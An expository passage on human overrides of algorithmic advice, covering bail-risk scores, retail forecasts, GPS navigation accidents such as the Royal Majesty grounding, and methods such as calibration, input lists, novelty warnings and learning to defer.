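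Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than decisions based on the score alone would have, and that requiring them to investigate every high-scoring child would not have helped. The evidence for these estimates is weaker than the evidence that injuries fell, because the law did not allow a comparison group in which decisions were based only on the score. The workers also knew what went into the score, had information of their own and discussed each case as a group, which are advantages the probation officers may have lacked.

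### When nobody sees the other outcome

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing a defendant until trial, and the judge demands cash bail instead. If the defendant can't pay and stays in jail, nobody will learn whether they would have committed a crime after release. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes people can observe. It makes the judge's mistakes hard to count, since we can see when a released defendant commits a crime but not when a jailed defendant would have committed none.

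Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, avoided part of the problem by running a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge saw a pretrial risk score's recommendation in about half of 1,891 cases and decided the rest without it. Suppose the judge releases 600 people who commit no crime in 1,000 cases without the score, and 620 in 1,000 cases with it. Because the cases were assigned at random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would commit no crime if released. The judge must therefore have demanded unnecessary bail from about 20 fewer people with the score, although nobody can identify them.

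In the actual trial, the score did not significantly change the judge's error rate. The judge went against the recommendation in roughly 30% of cases, usually to be more lenient, and seeing it raised agreement by only about 6 percentage points. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no clear sign that the judge was good at identifying wrong recommendations.

Following the score every time, however, would clearly have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge's decisions did. The score alone never decided a case, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how it would have performed. If unnecessary bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in a new crime, the judge did better than the score would have. If it is given less weight, the researchers can't tell from the data which is better. The results are interim and come from a single judge.

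Judges look worse in larger samples. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang used another method to account for the unseen outcomes in bail cases. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. This is compatible with the Wisconsin result, because a harsh score can do worse than one lenient judge there while a different algorithm does better than most judges elsewhere.

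An override can also look like a mistake because it serves an aim that the score does not measure. At a retailer, one of the four companies that Fildes and Goodwin studied, forecasters' upward adjustments increased the average error from 32% to 65%. The forecasters were often estimating how much stock the shops needed so that they would rarely run out, which is higher than the most likely demand. The adjustments might have been sensible for that aim, but the forecasters had never defined it clearly or worked out how much risk of running out was acceptable.

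Some unmeasured aims are bad. *Man and machine* reports that in criminal sentencing, a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all helped to predict when judges departed from an algorithm's advice. A judge may have a defensible reason to be lenient with a young defendant, but has none for treating defendants differently by race. Counting the overrides that turned out right or wrong can't separate defensible reasons from indefensible ones.

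### What separated helpful overrides from harmful ones

The clearest difference is whether the person had information that wasn't in the data. The buyers who did well with new car parts could ask a supplier, while many of the probation officers cited problems that the score already included. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a similar pattern in managers' stocking decisions. In 38% of decisions, the managers overrode the model when they probably shouldn't have, and in about 10% they failed to step in when they might have improved on it. Their judgment appeared more valuable when it drew on information missing from the historical data, as can happen with new products. But missing data alone isn't enough to justify an override, because a buyer who has heard nothing about a new part is guessing too.

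People may also know things about their colleagues that no database holds. At Peru's environmental enforcement agency, managers used to assign cases to analysts. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports an experiment in which an algorithm took over this task for randomly chosen analysts, and the share of cases finished on time fell by 5 percentage points. A manager may know, for example, that one analyst is quick with mining cases and another is about to go on leave.

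How a person's information enters the decision also seems to matter. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a later experiment at a chain that sells spare parts. This time, staff could change the demand forecast that went into the inventory algorithm, which still calculated the stock. Profitability rose by 4.92% compared with leaving everything to the algorithm. Only 521 of the 17,476 products were in their growth stage, so new products alone probably don't explain the gain. Someone who expects a part to sell better can raise its forecast without having to work out how many each store should hold. This resembles the demand experiment in which participants did better when they adjusted the algorithm's forecast only for their local information. However, the two retail experiments involved different decisions, so the contrast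 between a 5.77% loss and a 4.92% gain is only suggestive.

Some people may be better at overriding algorithms than others. *Man and machine* tentatively concludes from a study of 62 judges that those who outperform an algorithm are better at picking out the relevant signals from the additional information they have. If so, two judges could hear the same facts and only one of them would have good reason to override the algorithm.

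## Accidents in which drivers and crews followed satellite navigation

Probation officers and retail buyers often overrode algorithms they should have followed. In satellite navigation accidents, drivers and ships' officers usually make the opposite error and follow the system somewhere it should not have sent them. In some cases it is fair to ask why the person didn't look at the road, but in others nobody in the vehicle knew anything that could have justified an override.

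### A count made from news reports

In *Understanding “Death by GPS”* (2017), Lin, Kuehl and colleagues made the first systematic study of these accidents. They found no official record of them, so they searched a news database for English-language stories published from 2010 onward. They collected 408 relevant articles and discarded opinion columns and repeat reports, which left 158 incidents. Two researchers with degrees in geography and computer science then classified each incident by what had happened and what had gone wrong with the technology.

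The 158 incidents killed 52 people. Ninety were crashes, and in another 31 the vehicle got stranded or stuck. Others were only expensive or embarrassing, as when skiers heading for La Plagne in the Alps arrived in Plagne, 715 km away.

The news stories gave enough detail to classify the technical cause of 120 incidents. In 64 of them (53%), the map included the road, but a fact about it, which geographers call an attribute, was missing or wrong.

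| Missing or wrong attribute | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Physical characteristics, such as surface or width | 30 |
| Clearance height | 17 |
| Traffic rules | 5 |
| Temporary blockage | 3 |
| Ferry line recorded as a road | 3 |
| National border, private land or bridge limit | 6 |

Missing or incorrect data accounted for 53% of 158 satellite navigation incidents of every severity, and nobody died in most of them. Kemp's *On Death by GPS and the Search for a Safer Navigation System* mistakenly says such data caused more than half of the deadly events.

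Only three incidents involved temporary blockages, a category that would include flooded roads. Most of the missing facts were about lasting features, such as a dirt surface or a low bridge. A map company could have recorded these features long before the accident, and people who lived nearby probably already knew about them.

Lin and colleagues could tell where the driver came from in 63% of the incidents, and 78% of those drivers were outside their home region. Depending on where the other drivers came from, the share across all incidents could be anywhere from 49% to 86%. People use navigation more when they are away from home, so the figure doesn't prove that visitors run a greater risk on each trip.

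News reports are a biased sample. Journalists are more likely to report fatal accidents than minor ones, but they also miss deaths where no witness or other evidence pointed to the navigation device. Five English-speaking countries supplied 97% of the articles. Above all, nobody counted safe trips, so the study can't be used to calculate an accident rate. It also can't show whether people override navigation too rarely, because newspapers seldom report on drivers who ignored the navigation device, whether they avoided an accident or got lost.

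### How a bad road becomes the recommended route

A route planner stores roads as segments and, in its simplest form, looks for the route with the lowest total time:

$$\text{route time}=\sum_i\frac{\text{length}_i}{\text{assumed speed}_i}$$

Suppose a driver can take a 210 km highway at 90 km/h or a 120 km track. Nobody has recorded that the track is dirt, so the route planner assumes 60 km/h. It calculates 2 hours for the track and 2 hours 20 minutes for the highway, and recommends the track. At a realistic 20 km/h the track would take 6 hours, and after heavy rain a car might not get through at all. Nothing in the calculation looks unusual, so the driver hears the instruction to turn onto the track in the same confident tone as an instruction to stay on the highway.

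A planner searching for the fastest route also tends to choose roads that look fast because of mistakes in the data. When a mistake makes a road look slow, the planner avoids it and the driver loses a few minutes. A surprising shortcut is therefore more likely than an ordinary route to be based on an error, even when the map is accurate overall.

Drivers may take a strange route as a sign that the navigation device has found a shortcut, when it is a reason to suspect that the device has missed something. Lin and colleagues describe a British couple who were stranded with their children for four days on an unsealed road in Australia, which torrential rain had turned to mud. The family had taken the strange route for a significant shortcut.

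A Canadian couple in Nevada chose the shortest-path option on their navigation device, which took them onto a little-maintained road. They were stranded for 49 days, and the husband died. The device gave them the route they asked for, but a driver who doesn't know the area can't tell from the word "shortest" what kind of road to expect. Lin and colleagues count this among 18 cases in which the problem was the choice of route option.

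Turning back also adds more time the further the driver has gone. In the example above, refusing the track at the junction adds 20 minutes to the trip. If the first half of the track takes an hour, as the planner estimated, the driver then has an estimated one hour left. Turning back at that point would mean an hour's drive to the junction and then 2 hours 20 minutes on the highway, which is 140 minutes longer than continuing.

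Now suppose the driver thinks throughout that there is a 3% chance of an impassable stretch ahead, and that getting stuck is as bad as losing 3,000 minutes, as in the flooded valley. At the junction, taking the track is worse than taking the highway by about 71 minutes on average. Halfway along, continuing is better than turning back by about 46 minutes on average. The same 3% risk therefore justifies avoiding the track at the junction but not turning back halfway along. Drivers may also be stubborn, but even a perfectly rational one would need a stronger doubt to override the navigation late than early.

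### What residents know and what anyone can see

Two kinds of fact can stop a driver from following a bad route. *Standing local knowledge* is what people learn by living in a place, for instance that nobody clears a certain mountain road in winter. A *fact in plain sight* is something anyone at the spot can check, such as water across the road or a sign giving the height of a bridge.

Residents can use what they already know about local roads to reject a route before they set off, when changing it is easiest. Visitors don't have that knowledge, which is a large part of why they use the planner. It makes little sense to expect a couple from Canada to know which roads in rural Nevada get regular maintenance. The most one could ask is that they take precautions that don't require local knowledge, such as staying on main roads in remote country or asking someone at the last gas station about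 the route.

Drivers who don't know an area can still reasonably be expected to respond to what they can see. One driver in Lin and colleagues' collection of accidents drove into a swamp and explained, "I don't know the area at all". Not knowing the area is a good reason to take the recommended road, but a much weaker reason to continue into a swamp, unless darkness or bad weather hid it.

Many of the crashes involved objects the driver could in principle have seen. In 42% of them, the vehicle hit an overhead bridge or an object such as a building, wall or guardrail, compared with under 2% of crashes in a sample of US police reports. Trucks were especially prone to accidents caused by attributes missing from the map data. Even in an unfamiliar town, a truck driver usually knows the vehicle's height and can read the sign on a bridge, while a route planner designed for cars lacks both pieces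 of local information.

Drivers sometimes follow satellite navigation even when they can see evidence against it. *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*, from the Swiss National Science Foundation, describes a hiking trail in Herisau where cars and delivery trucks keep getting stuck. The trail is a steep gravel road closed to vehicles, but drivers looking for a nearby street follow their navigation past the signs.

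Drivers can see a hazard and still fail to recognize it in time. In another of Lin and colleagues' cases, a driver at night came to a freeway ramp that ran right beside a railroad track. When the device gave the instruction to turn right, the driver turned onto the rails. Ten kilometers later a train destroyed the car, though the driver jumped out in time. Lin and colleagues suspect that the screen made things worse in three similar cases. Navigation software often moves the car's displayed position to the nearest road to correct for small errors in the satellite signal, so the screen could show a car on the road when it was actually on the rails.

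Relying on satellite navigation may also leave people knowing less about their surroundings. Kemp describes a 2020 study by Louisa Dahmani in which people explored a virtual environment and then drew a map of it. The heaviest users of satellite navigation drew the least informative maps. People with a poor sense of direction may use navigation more, so this comparison can't show that navigation was the cause. But if it was, someone could live in a town for years and know little more about its back roads than a visitor.

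### A collapsed bridge and a closed road that was open

On September 30, 2022, Philip Paxson was driving home from his daughter's birthday party in Hickory, North Carolina, when his car fell from a collapsed bridge into a creek and he drowned. His family sued Google for negligence, claiming that he was following Google Maps and that the company had been told of the collapse (Schoenbaum, 2023).

The bridge had partly collapsed in 2013. The highway patrol said that barricades normally blocked the road but had been vandalized and were missing that night, according to the news site Mahoning Matters. It was dark and raining.

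Paxson lived about ten minutes away by car, so a study that divides drivers into locals and visitors would probably count him as a local. Yet he apparently didn't know about this bridge, and there was no barrier to warn him. He had no evidence against the machine's advice, so following it was not automation bias, and nobody could reasonably expect a driver in that position to override it.

According to Schoenbaum, emails in the court file show that a Hickory resident reported the collapse to Google in September 2020, using the app's feature for suggesting corrections. In November 2020 Google confirmed that it had received a report and was reviewing it. The family alleges that the company did nothing further. The lack of traffic was another clue, since no car carrying a phone could have crossed the gap in nine years.

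In November 2024, three men died near Bareilly in northern India when their car went off an unfinished bridge, reportedly while they were using Google Maps. The map showed a route across. A missing section of bridge is clear evidence that the map is wrong, but a driver who first sees it from a few meters away may have no time to stop.

Navigation apps can also give directions based on false information. Loupia (2026) reports in *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* that in September 2026 Google Maps showed the A9, a main road in Scotland, as closed when it was open. It diverted drivers onto a single-track country road, and residents of three villages in Perthshire couldn't get out of their homes. deCourville (2026) describes days of major traffic problems in *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland*.

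Drivers on the A9 could see that the road was open where they were, but they could infer little from that about a closure farther ahead. It was sensible for each driver to accept a slow detour in response to the warning. The villagers were the most likely to know that the small road couldn't take the traffic, but they weren't choosing the route.

In November 2023, Google Maps sent drivers returning from Las Vegas along a dirt track in the Mojave Desert (Pujol, 2026, *Google Maps les envoie en plein désert, 5 000 dollars de dégâts*). Other cars on the detour may have made it look more trustworthy than it was. A driver who sees several cars turn onto a track may conclude that the other drivers know it is a good road, but if they are all using the same app, the number of cars adds hardly any evidence.

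### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty had far more opportunity to notice an error than Paxson did. On June 10, 1995, the ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board when it ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the official investigation report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty*, in 1997.

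About 52 minutes after the ship left port, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. Without a satellite signal, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating each new position from the last known one and the ship's speed and compass heading. Those estimates ignored the wind and current, which pushed the ship off course by an average of about half a mile every hour.

The receiver's only warning to the officers was a one-second chirp, followed by the letters "DR" and "SOL" on a small screen in the chart room, behind their main console. It also marked the positions it sent to the autopilot as invalid. A different company had built the autopilot, and its designers had not programmed it to check that mark. They expected a receiver that had lost the satellite signal to send blank positions or repeat the same one. The autopilot therefore kept steering by the estimates as if they came from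 satellites.

The autopilot had a loud alarm for bad positions, which worked by comparing the receiver's position with the autopilot's own estimate from speed and heading. It sounded if the two differed by more than 200 meters. Let $e$ be the estimate and $d$ the drift that the estimate leaves out. With a working satellite signal, the difference between the two positions is

$$(e+d)-e=d$$

so the alarm can detect a large drift. After the cable came loose, the receiver was estimating from the same speed and heading as the autopilot, and the difference became

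$$e-e=0$$

The ship could now drift any distance without setting off the alarm. The officers also plotted its position on a paper chart every hour, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart repeated any error on the screen. Like the radiologists who treated the AI as if it had examined a different X-ray, the officers had sources that agreed only because they shared the same information.

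During the last few hours, there was plenty of evidence that didn't come from the GPS:

| Time | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 18:45 to 19:20 | Radar shows an object where the first buoy of the shipping lane should be, but glare hides it from view | The chief officer takes it for that buoy. It was probably a different one, about 17 miles west of the lane |
| From about 20:30 | Lookouts report a yellow light, then several high red lights | The second officer acknowledges the reports and takes no action |
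| By 21:45 | The second buoy has not appeared | The second officer tells the captain that he has seen it |
| After 22:10 | A lookout reports blue and white water ahead | The second officer takes no action |
| 22:25 | The ship runs aground | |

The first mistake is the easiest to understand, because the wrong buoy happened to appear about when and where the chief officer expected the right one. But he didn't identify the buoy by sight, as he should have, and he didn't tell the captain this.

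The second officer had much less excuse. He later said he reported seeing the missing buoy because he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that perhaps the radar had failed to pick it up. He was using the GPS position to explain away evidence that it was wrong, and a person who always does this will never accept any observation as evidence against the machine.

The crew could have checked the GPS against Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system that showed the correct position at the time of the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. His account is hard to reconcile with the ship's drift, which should have been well over ten miles by then, and the NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the two systems. A wider radar range would have shown Nantucket. Someone had also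 left the depth alarm at its harbor setting of 0 meters instead of the 3 meters normally used at sea. At 3 meters, it might have warned the crew as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

This was automation bias, because the officers kept following the machine when evidence against it was available. They were trained and had a chart, a second navigation system and two lookouts, so they could have checked the machine without local knowledge of the coast.

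The system had worked well for over three years, though, and earlier problems with the GPS signal had been obvious because the map on the radar screen jumped about and the alarm usually sounded. This time neither happened, so the officers had some reason to think that nothing was wrong. The NTSB suggests that they had come to depend on the alarm, which was meant as a backup, instead of reading the status on the receiver.

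### A missing fact and a lost signal

A route planner without data on road surfaces is always missing the same information, so a driver can learn to allow for it. The Royal Majesty's navigation system normally had satellite data but lost it on this voyage. Telling the officers that the system used satellite data would not have helped, since that was true on any other voyage.

The navigation system's good record was also misleading, because years of accurate positions with a satellite signal were very little evidence of its accuracy without one. The error was harmless at first, when the ship was half a mile off course in the open ocean, and became dangerous only as the ship approached the shoals. To catch a failure like this, a user needs to know the system's current state or regularly compare its output with a source that doesn't share its inputs.

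Knowing an area well may not protect someone from a wrong GPS position. Johnson, Shea and Holloway, in *The Role of Trust and Interaction in Global Positioning System Related Accidents*, describe a New Zealand skipper who ran onto a rock near Waiheke Island in 2006. He was familiar with the coast and knew where the dangerous rocks were, but his GPS display showed them at a safe distance, and as far as he knew it had always been accurate. A lookout saw broken water ahead, and about ten seconds later the boat hit the rock. The next day, the display showed the boat on top of a small island.

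The skipper knew where the rocks were, but he could use that knowledge only if he also knew where his boat was, and he relied on the GPS for that. A resident following phone directions through fog or darkness could make the same mistake. They may know that a bridge is closed but not realize they are on the road to it.

### Who took the blame and what changed

The NTSB blamed the Royal Majesty's officers for relying too much on the automation, the second officer for ignoring several signs that the ship was off course, and the cruise line for inadequate training. It also faulted the design of the navigation system and the procedures for using it, and found that weak international standards for training and equipment contributed. After the accident, the autopilot's manufacturer updated how its systems read position data and took steps to keep receivers with a dead-reckoning mode out of those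 systems.

In the Hickory case, the family sued Google, its parent company, and the parties it held responsible for the bridge. Google expressed sympathy and said its goal was to provide accurate routes. McGraw Hill's *Family Sues Google for Father's Death* (2023) raises the possible defense of contributory negligence, under which a victim's own carelessness can defeat a claim in North Carolina. Under that defense, it matters whether the driver could see the hazard or would have had to know about it already, because a driver can hardly be careless for not knowing about an unmarked gap in the dark.

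In an earlier American case, described by the legal information site Enjuris, a car hit a pedestrian who was following Google's walking directions along a busy rural highway without sidewalks. The court found that Google did not owe her the duty that a negligence claim requires. The two cases differ in what the victim could see, since a pedestrian can see traffic and a lack of sidewalks. After the deaths near Bareilly, Indian police opened a case that named road engineers and an unidentified Google Maps official.

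Map corrections have often come late. According to Hiru News, Google Maps kept showing the Hickory bridge as usable until days after Paxson's family sued, almost a year after his death. Navigation devices also commonly display a general warning to pay attention to the road. Drivers see the same message on every trip, so they can't learn from it which roads are dangerous, and Lin and colleagues note that such blanket warnings are known to be ineffective.

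Researchers at the University of St. Gallen later examined 90 incidents from 2010 to 2023 that they found in English-language media. These were generally less dramatic, mostly traffic jams and heavy vehicles on unsuitable roads. The SNSF reports that the usual response was a local fix, such as closing a residential street to through traffic or banning a turn. The researchers warn that such fixes often just move the cars to the next neighborhood. Google apologized for the Mojave detour, but Pujol reports that a sheriff in Arizona was warning drivers about the app again in the summer of 2026.

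## How an advisor can show what it does not know

Suppose an advisor makes 1,000 recommendations, reports 90% confidence in each and is right 900 times. It is perfectly calibrated, but 20 of its recommendations are wrong because of facts outside its data. A user who could identify those 20 would override them and follow the rest, which are right 92% of the time. The advisor's reported confidence doesn't help the user identify them, because it is 90% in every case.

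If $R$ means that the recommendation is right, $c$ is the stated confidence and $U$ is a local fact, an advisor can be calibrated, with $P(R\mid c)=c$, even if $P(R\mid c,U)\neq c$. A better statistical method would not solve this problem, because the 20 cases look like the other 980 in the advisor's data. To reveal a blind spot, the advisor has to tell the user something besides its confidence.

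### What a confidence figure is good for

Confidence figures help people judge how far the shared information settles a question. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) reports two online experiments in which people made better decisions when they saw a calibrated uncertainty figure for each case than when they saw only the AI's prediction. A user with local information also needs the figure as starting odds to adjust in light of that information.

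An advisor may help the average user more by overstating its confidence than by reporting it accurately. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) gave people tasks such as naming the city in a photograph, then showed them advice that was about 80% accurate. People changed their answers only about half the time. When the researchers exaggerated the advisor's confidence, people's final answers became more accurate. The researchers do not recommend this in practice because it can mislead users.

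An advisor that overstates its confidence would be especially risky for someone with local information. If the screen shows 90% when the advisor's true confidence is 75%, a local fact strong enough to justify an override can seem too weak.

### A list of inputs and their dates

The simplest way for an advisor to show what it does not know is to list the facts it uses. Such a list reduced errors in the demand-forecasting experiment. A driver can see from the list that the planner receives no flood reports, but this helps only if the driver has a reason to think of a flood.

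Some users will also misunderstand how the advisor works. In a hiring experiment by McLaughlin and Spiess, a note beside each recommendation said that the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type and had no information about the role. Of the 961 participants who received recommendations, 376 still answered at least one question about their algorithm incorrectly. Well-designed recommendations clearly helped those who answered correctly, but the results for the others were too noisy to show much.

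A list of inputs can be accurate and still mislead when one of them has failed, as on the Royal Majesty. Showing when each input was last updated solves part of this problem. If the planner's screen shows that the flood sensor's last reading came at 6:40, a driver who sets out at nine knows that the reading does not reflect the past two hours of rain.

With a lost-input alarm, the user doesn't have to check the dates. If the flood sensor normally reports every ten minutes, the software can sound an alarm after thirty minutes without a reading. For this to work, the software must record a missing value as missing. The faulty child-protection software in Allegheny County often replaced the true value with a zero, which looks like real data.

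Poor inputs are harder to detect than missing ones. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with an AI ultrasound tool. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. With five patients, that is the difference between two correct answers and five, so the exact range means little. The AI received images every time, so an alarm for missing images would not have gone off. The review recommends checking the quality of the scan and having the AI decline to answer when it can't handle the input.

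### Highlighting the facts that matter in this case

Few people will read a list of forty inputs before each decision. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) study an algorithm that picks out a few facts about each case for a person to consider, without recommending a decision. For example, a hiring manager might see the four most relevant lines of an application and combine them with what they learned in the interview.

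Which facts an algorithm should highlight depends on how people interpret what it leaves out. Let $X_I$ be the highlighted facts and $\sigma(X)=I$ the event that the algorithm chose to highlight them. A naive reader considers only the facts themselves and forms the belief $P(\cdot\mid X_I)$, while a sophisticated reader also considers that the algorithm chose them and forms $P(\cdot\mid X_I,\sigma(X)=I)$. Suppose a route planner highlights whatever is most unusual about a road and does not mention the surface. A sophisticated driver infers that the surface is normal, while a naive one assumes an average chance that it is bad.

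Guo and Spiess recommend designing for the naive reader, because the best selection of facts for sophisticated readers can be impractical to compute and can serve naive readers arbitrarily badly. In a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul, choosing up to ten facts separately for each home cut the reader's error by more than half compared with showing the same facts for every home. It also did better than showing all 43 facts other than the price, because some true details mislead readers about a particular home. The simulated readers were mathematical models, so real people may gain less.

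Highlighted facts are useful to people with local information, who can check them. If the planner highlights that the valley road is dry, a driver standing in the rain can tell that the data is out of date. But if the planner doesn't mention flooding, a sophisticated driver could misread the omission, which might mean that there is no flood or that the planner has no flood data. A good display would distinguish the two. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of how people respond to AI errors, note that telling users explicitly that no source data exist can change what they do. They add that an organization's AI advisor is unlikely to do this unprompted.

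### A warning that the case is unusual

Software can also warn the user when a case differs from the training data. With a single number this is easy. If past orders average 100 with a standard deviation of 10, an order of 150 is five standard deviations away. For many features at once, a common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

where $x$ is the new case, $\mu$ the average of the training cases and $\Sigma$ a table of how the features vary together. A tall, heavy person is then less unusual than a tall person who weighs very little.

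These warnings have worked well in tests with users. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, people who saw a mixture of ordinary and unusual cases strayed much further from the best prediction than people who saw only one kind, a problem that resembles naive advice weighting. Warnings on the unusual cases reduced the deviation by 35%, endorsements on the ordinary ones reduced it by 28%, and using both reduced it by 49%. Endorsements are a useful addition because people also need to know when not to adjust good advice.

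An advisor's confidence does not reliably show when a case is unfamiliar to it. *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning* (2021) found that on two datasets, some models were more confident about unfamiliar cases than about familiar ones. *PolypSAM-Open* reports that a standard model for finding polyps during a colonoscopy rated surgical instruments as more familiar than polyps. The model drew neat outlines around the instruments, and nothing showed the doctor that anything was wrong.

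But an advisor can be right about an unusual case, as the AI weather forecasts of record heat showed. *Diagnostic Accuracy Is Not Deployment Value* (2026) tested a distance score on three AI models that predict the energy of materials. The score separated new materials from familiar ones almost perfectly, but its correlation with the size of the models' errors was only between −0.10 and 0.32. It also gave no warning of a failure on a familiar family of materials, which it ranked between 19th and 24th out of 35 for novelty.

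A more basic limitation is that the software can only compare the facts it has. Without flood data, it can't distinguish a flooded valley road from the same road on any other morning. A warning that a case is unusual can therefore help when the advisor has a good description of a situation it has rarely encountered, but not when a missing fact leaves the description looking normal.

### Silence

When an advisor is likely to be wrong, making no recommendation may be better than making one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The effect may be smaller with a real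 system, because the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

A recommendation can also put pressure on somebody who has good reason to reject it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a person who expects extra blame for a mistake made against the algorithm's advice. Suppose a judge considers a crime by a released defendant three times as bad as needless detention. The judge should release anyone whose chance of offending is at most

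$$\frac{1}{1+3}=25\%$$

If the algorithm recommends detention and the judge fears blame worth another 2 units, the threshold falls to

$$\frac{1}{1+3+2}\approx 17\%$$

The judge now detains a defendant with a 20% chance of offending, even though that figure already includes everything the judge knows and everything the recommendation implies. If the algorithm had returned "don't know", the judge could have applied the 25% threshold. Withholding a recommendation also loses information, so McLaughlin and Spiess suggest doing it mainly in borderline cases, where a recommendation adds the least.

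### Learning when to defer

The simplest rule is for the algorithm to refer a case to a person whenever its confidence falls below some level, such as 80%. This rule ignores whether the person would do any better. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposes *learning to defer*, which trains the algorithm to account for the person's strengths and weaknesses when deciding whether to refer a case.

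For each past case $i$, the method needs the recorded facts $x_i$, the true answer $y_i$ and the person's decision $m_i$. From these it learns a prediction $\hat y_i$ and a switch $s_i$, which is 0 if the algorithm decides and 1 if the person does. If all mistakes are equally bad, training aims to minimize the share of cases that end in a mistake:

$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[(1-s_i)\,\mathbf 1(\hat y_i\neq y_i)+s_i\,\mathbf 1(m_i\neq y_i)\Big]$$

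Each $\mathbf 1(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The first term counts the algorithm's mistakes in the cases it keeps, and the second counts the person's mistakes in the cases it refers. The simple rule corresponds to replacing the second term with a fixed penalty per referral, as if the person were equally reliable in every case.

Madras and colleagues give the example of a type of melanoma without the usual dark pigment. An algorithm may be bad at recognizing it, but if doctors are worse, the algorithm should still decide. The table adds invented numbers for 100 cases of each kind, on the assumption that the algorithm's confidence matches its accuracy.

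| Kind of case | Algorithm alone | Doctor alone | Refer if confidence is below 80% | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark moles | 95 right | 90 right | Algorithm: 95 | Algorithm: 95 |
| Pale skin marks | 60 right | 50 right | Doctor: 50 | Algorithm: 60 |
| Unexplained fevers | 85 right | 93 right | Algorithm: 85 | Doctor: 93 |
| Total out of 300 | 240 | 233 | 230 | 248 |

The confidence rule does worse than the algorithm alone because it refers to the doctors the kind of case they need the most help with. It also leaves fever cases to the algorithm, although doctors do better on them, perhaps because they ask about recent travel.

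Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that the best rule is to defer when

$$\max_y P(Y=y\mid x)\le P(M=Y\mid x)$$

or in words, when the person is at least as likely as the algorithm to be right about a case with these recorded facts. Minimizing $L$ directly is too hard computationally, so they treat "defer" as one more possible answer and minimize a smoother penalty on each training case:

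$$-\log p_y(x)-\mathbf 1(m=y)\,\log p_{\text{defer}}(x)$$

Here $p_y(x)$ and $p_{\text{defer}}(x)$ are the probabilities that the algorithm assigns to the correct answer and to deferring. The first term always rewards the correct answer, while the second rewards deferring only if the person got that case right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the ideal solution to this easier problem follows the best rule.

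The method needs records of human decisions because the algorithm never receives the doctor's extra facts. The records don't include patients' answers about travel, only evidence that doctors are right about fevers unusually often. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) uses the same kind of data, without the person's extra information, and also allows a limit on the share of cases the algorithm can refer to a busy person. Madras and colleagues suggest that the records could come from many decision-makers, so a new doctor may not need a long history first.

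Learning to defer can identify kinds of case in which people tend to know more, but not the individual case in which somebody knows something decisive. In the earlier example, an unseen fact makes the advisor wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases. If those 20 look like the other 980, the algorithm has to defer on all 1,000 or on none. A person who would get 850 right alone, including all 20, would never receive any of them, because the advisor is right more often overall.

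In the version by Madras and colleagues, the algorithm's prediction is also final whenever it doesn't defer. A doctor who knew something decisive about a patient with a dark mole couldn't use it in those cases. For the system to benefit from broken-leg facts, people also need to be able to override the algorithm when it doesn't defer.

### Recommendations that allow for local information

McLaughlin and Spiess ran a hiring experiment in which people could override every recommendation, and they designed some of the algorithms with those overrides in mind. The 1,083 participants each judged the same 25 invented applicants. They knew which role each applicant wanted, and that all of the engineering applicants, 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants were good. The algorithms had only each applicant's personality type, from A to E.

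| Algorithm | Type A | Types B and C | Type D | Type E | Participants' correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | – | – | – | – | 69.5% |
| Predictive | Don't hire | Hire | Hire | Hire | 76.2% |
| Triage | Don't hire | Silent | Hire | Hire | 78.8% |
| Complementary triage | Don't hire | Silent | Hire | Don't hire | 80.1% |
| Complementary | Don't hire | Hire | Hire | Don't hire | 81.6% |

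The predictive algorithm gave the best recommendation for each personality type on average. The complementary algorithm ignored the engineers and gave the best recommendation for everyone else, on the assumption that participants would hire engineers whatever it recommended.

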